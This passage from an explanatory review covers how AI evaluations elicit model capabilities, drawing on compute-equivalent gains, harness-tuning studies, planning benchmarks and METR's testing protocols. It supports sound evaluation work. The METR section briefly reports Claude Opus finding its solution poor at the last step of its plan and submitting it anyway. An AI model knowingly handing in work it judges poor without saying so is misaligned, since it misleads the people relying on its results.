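Here *C* is the compute used to train the model, and *C*′ is the compute needed to train a model that does equally well without the addition. For example, the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM scored higher on GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting than the 540-billion-parameter version did without it. Google trained both on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about nine times as much compute to train (540 ÷ 62).

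Davidson and colleagues took their data from published papers instead of running their own experiments, and all of those papers predate reasoning models. The last column of this table is an inference from the retests described in earlier sections.

| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | Compute per answer | With a reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | About 9 on GSM8K | Up to 10 times | Mostly gone, since the model reasons anyway |
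| A few solved examples | Over 26 on one benchmark, about 2 on two others | 5 to 50 times | Probably small, unless the examples convey an unstated rule or format |
| A verifier choosing among 100 solutions | Over 26 on GSM8K | 200 times | Could last on tasks the model solves only sometimes |
| A web browser | About 13 on a set of long-form questions | No change | Likely to last, since thinking can't supply missing facts |

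None of the numbers should carry over. Calculating the chain-of-thought figure requires a score without written reasoning, which is no longer available for many flagship models. The scale also assumes that a developer would use the extra compute for more pretraining, but much of the improvement in reasoning models comes from reinforcement learning.

Some of the figures were doubtful even in 2023. The largest PaLM model had too little training for its size, which made scaling look less useful than it was and prompting more useful. With newer models, Davidson and colleagues got much lower estimates for chain-of-thought prompting. A gain can also look enormous because extra training barely helps on a particular test. For one model that combined special training data with voting, their formula gave a gain of 1.2 million on MATH, and they warned that some of these estimates were implausibly high.

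Their advice to evaluators has held up better. They recommend testing for dangerous capabilities with the best available additions, treating the result as a lower bound, and leaving a safety margin by acting before a model reaches the level that would cause concern. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy as an example of such a margin, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time. A threshold this low is reasonable because someone who can make 20 independent attempts and recognise a success would succeed with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%.

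### Which models gain from a better harness

Much of today's elicitation work goes into the agent harness, or scaffold, which is the software that gives a model prompts, tools, memory and reusable written procedures, often called skills. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much six models gained when another model repeatedly improved their harness using records of earlier attempts. They scored each task before using its record for an update, so no model benefited from having seen the task. The tests covered software repair (SWE-bench Verified), tool use (MCP-Atlas) and skill-based tasks in many fields (SkillsBench).

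| Model | Gain in points, software repair | Gain in points, tool use | Gain in points, skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | +4.4 from 3.6% | +1.0 from 3.6% | +5.8 from 0.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | +19.3 from 20.7% | +4.3 from 25.0% | +1.1 from 4.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +15.8 from 26.2% | +7.0 from 28.0% | +7.0 from 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +2.4 from 66.0% | +3.6 from 42.4% | +15.1 from 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.8 from 73.2% | +3.2 from 54.0% | +3.5 from 24.4% |
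| Claude Opus 4.6 | +2.6 from 74.2% | +3.6 from 61.0% | +5.8 from 25.6% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that mid-tier models gain most. A mid-tier model did gain the most on each test, but it was a different model each time, and Qwen3-235B gained the most on software repair and the least on skills. The claim that weak models gain little has less support, because Qwen3-32B gained more than any of the three Claude models on software repair and as much as Opus on skills. Each gain is also the best of three, one for each model that wrote the updates, which favours lucky results. The skills scores are consistent with a test of 86 tasks, so a difference of 5.8 points would be five tasks.

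The explanation for the weakest model's limited gains is more convincing. A better harness can't reveal much about a model that doesn't use it, and on the skills test Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in 25% of its attempts, compared with 96% for Opus. When it did load one, it followed the instructions 14% of the time, compared with 76% for Opus.

*HarnessX* (2026) appears to contradict this, because its weakest model, Qwen3.5-9B, usually gained most. But on software repair, that model started at 23.6% and gained 18.2 points, very close to the result for Qwen3-235B in the table. *HarnessX*'s weakest model started about where the other study's middle models did, so on this test the starting score may predict the gain better than the model's rank within its study.

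Which model writes the changes may matter too. Lin and colleagues found a difference of at most 3.1 points between the best and worst writers of updates, but they allowed changes only to prompts, skills and memories, so there was less that an update could break. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), where each model modified its own harness, the stronger model in each family gained more, and GPT-5.6 Luna's average score fell 9.23 points. Luna's main mistake was in how its harness shortened the history of earlier steps. An evaluator therefore can't estimate the elicitation gap from a model's general ability and has to try several harnesses.

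### Can language models plan?

The claim that language models can't plan shows how a conclusion about older models can become outdated. In a planning task, the model must produce a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, such as restacking blocks in a given order. A program can check every step, so a plan that only looks plausible gets no credit. Early studies found that language models failed at even simple planning tasks, and that chain-of-thought prompting and self-critique did not reliably help.

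*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) retested the claim within a week of o1-preview's release, using 600 block-stacking problems and 600 disguised versions with the same structure but different words.

| Model, no examples | Ordinary problems solved | Disguised problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 of 600 | 1 of 600 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 of 600 | 5 of 600 |
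| o1-preview | 587 of 600 | 317 of 600 |

On 110 problems that needed at least 20 steps, o1-preview still solved only 23.6%, and it recognised only 27% of unsolvable problems as unsolvable. Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that a cap on reasoning tokens limited its performance. With one worked example in the prompt, it solved 247 of the disguised problems instead of 317, so a test that always included an example would have understated its accuracy by 12 percentage points. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), pairing o1 models with outside verifiers raised performance further and ensured that any plan the system returned was correct.

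In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp then used much harder problems, some with hundreds of blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. They wrote 360 new tasks in eight domains, checked every plan with a program, and made a version of the tasks with random strings in place of all the names.

| System | Ordinary tasks solved | Tasks solved with random names |
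|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

So the general claim that language models can't plan is out of date. Gemini's lead over the best conventional planner depends on the mix of tasks, since it won in four domains and lost in the other four. The conventional planner also typically takes seconds on a single processor core, while the models need racks of specialised chips.

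Every model received the same prompt, with two worked examples from other domains and a list of common pitfalls, so better prompting can't explain the rise from 0 to 245. The prompt might still have held some models back, as the single example did with o1-preview, but Corrêa and colleagues didn't test the models without the examples.

### How METR runs its tests

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has published some of the most detailed accounts of elicitation. In its example guidelines, METR (2024) recommends giving a model at least chain-of-thought reasoning, a command line and a way to manage long tasks. Evaluators then improve the setup on a set of development tasks and measure the result on separate test tasks. How they treat a failure depends on its cause:

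| Type of failure | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The program cuts off the instructions | Fix it, even during the final test |
| Real | The model misunderstands a technical concept | Try to fix it on the development tasks, then let it count |
| Trade-off | The model checks every step and runs out of tokens | Either treatment, as decided beforehand |

METR calls these recommendations informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation with them.

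METR mostly uses two general scaffolds. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe prompts for advice before each action, generates several options and has the model rate them, much as tree of thoughts does. METR (2026) compared these with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models. It compared their time horizons, meaning how long a task would take a human if the model completes it half the time.

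The specialised products, Claude Code and Codex, brought no clear benefit. When METR repeatedly resampled its data, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex than with Triframe in 14.5%. Both products use much longer prompts, which include instructions to keep to-do lists. In one run, Opus found at the last step of its four-step plan that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway.

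METR gave Opus 8 million tokens per run and GPT-5 16 million. Raising the limit for Opus with Claude Code to 32 million barely changed the estimate, so a shortage of tokens probably didn't hide an advantage. METR also read transcripts of surprising failures and found that its scoring program had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks. The account doesn't specify an effort level for either model, which matters because effort can change an agent's score a lot.

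### What an inherited protocol can get wrong

A test protocol designed for older models can prevent a model from reasoning. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) states that language models perform poorly on classical planning. Its own planning tests used one non-reasoning model, Qwen2.5-72B, at temperature 0 with a limit of 2,048 tokens. They prompted it to reason through the states but return only the list of actions, and their program rejected any output with a line that wasn't a valid action. The model had no separate thinking section, so it had nowhere to write its reasoning.

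On 40 block-stacking problems, Qwen's success rate fell from 67.5% to 40.0% when meaningless names replaced the originals. This is good evidence that Qwen relies on familiar words when it answers directly, but it doesn't show that language models in general do so to the same degree. In a similar test by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could use up to 65,536 reasoning tokens, lost only 14 of its 245 solved tasks.

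The same kind of protocol can make a new method look better than it is. If the old settings lower the baseline score, the method gets credit for reversing that drop, as probably happened with worked examples in the AIME tests of DeepSeek's smaller models.

A baseline can also be weak because it gets less compute. LATS, for example, is an agent that searches through possible programs and tests them. On HumanEval, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with an ordinary few-shot prompt. Davidson and colleagues count this as a compute-equivalent gain of more than 10, but they also estimate that LATS used 80 times as much compute per problem. To show that the search itself helps, a researcher would have to compare LATS with 80 separate attempts by GPT-3.5, using the same tests.

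Even a result measured against a fair baseline on one model may not hold for the next. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that a planning harness raised GPT-5-mini's average on four sets of planning problems from 76.6% to 91.6%. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% with or without it. The harness also helped GPT-5.4 a lot, but that model can run with reasoning off, so its effort setting could account for part of the gain.

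### Fixed or tuned to each model

If every model gets the same prompt, tools and limits, a difference in score is easier to attribute to the model. This let Corrêa and colleagues compare GPT-3.5 with GPT-5. A fixed protocol also stops evaluators from working harder on the model they hope will win.

But the same setup doesn't suit every model equally. METR's preliminary results suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so using only one of them would favour one model. Keeping a protocol unchanged for years may also be impossible. When METR (2026) moved to a new set of tasks and to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation software, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, and some, such as GPT-2, would have needed major scaffold changes. The new estimates mostly fell within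 the old margins of error, which is some evidence that the series remains comparable.

Tuning creates a different problem, because choosing the best of many setups also selects for luck. Suppose ten prompts are equally good, and each has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. Each score has a standard error of 5 points, and the highest of the ten will average about 58%. On new tasks, the winning prompt will average 50%. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) warns that a harness's higher score may likewise reflect adaptation to the tasks used to tune it. It also found that harnesses tuned this way often solved new tasks but failed some that the agent had solved before.

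METR separates development tasks from test tasks, which guards against this. Its rule for spurious failures needs more care when evaluators compare methods. If they repair such failures for a new method but not for the baseline, the repairs alone will make the new method look better. Each model or method should therefore get the same repairs.

An evaluator can run both protocols and report both scores. The fixed score shows the trend, and the gain from tuning, measured on unseen tasks, is a minimum estimate of the elicitation gap. For a decision about dangerous capabilities, the higher score matters more, because a determined user won't keep to the evaluator's default prompt. METR also suggests having a second team try to improve the result. If that team quickly raises the score a lot, the first evaluation was not a safe basis for releasing the model.
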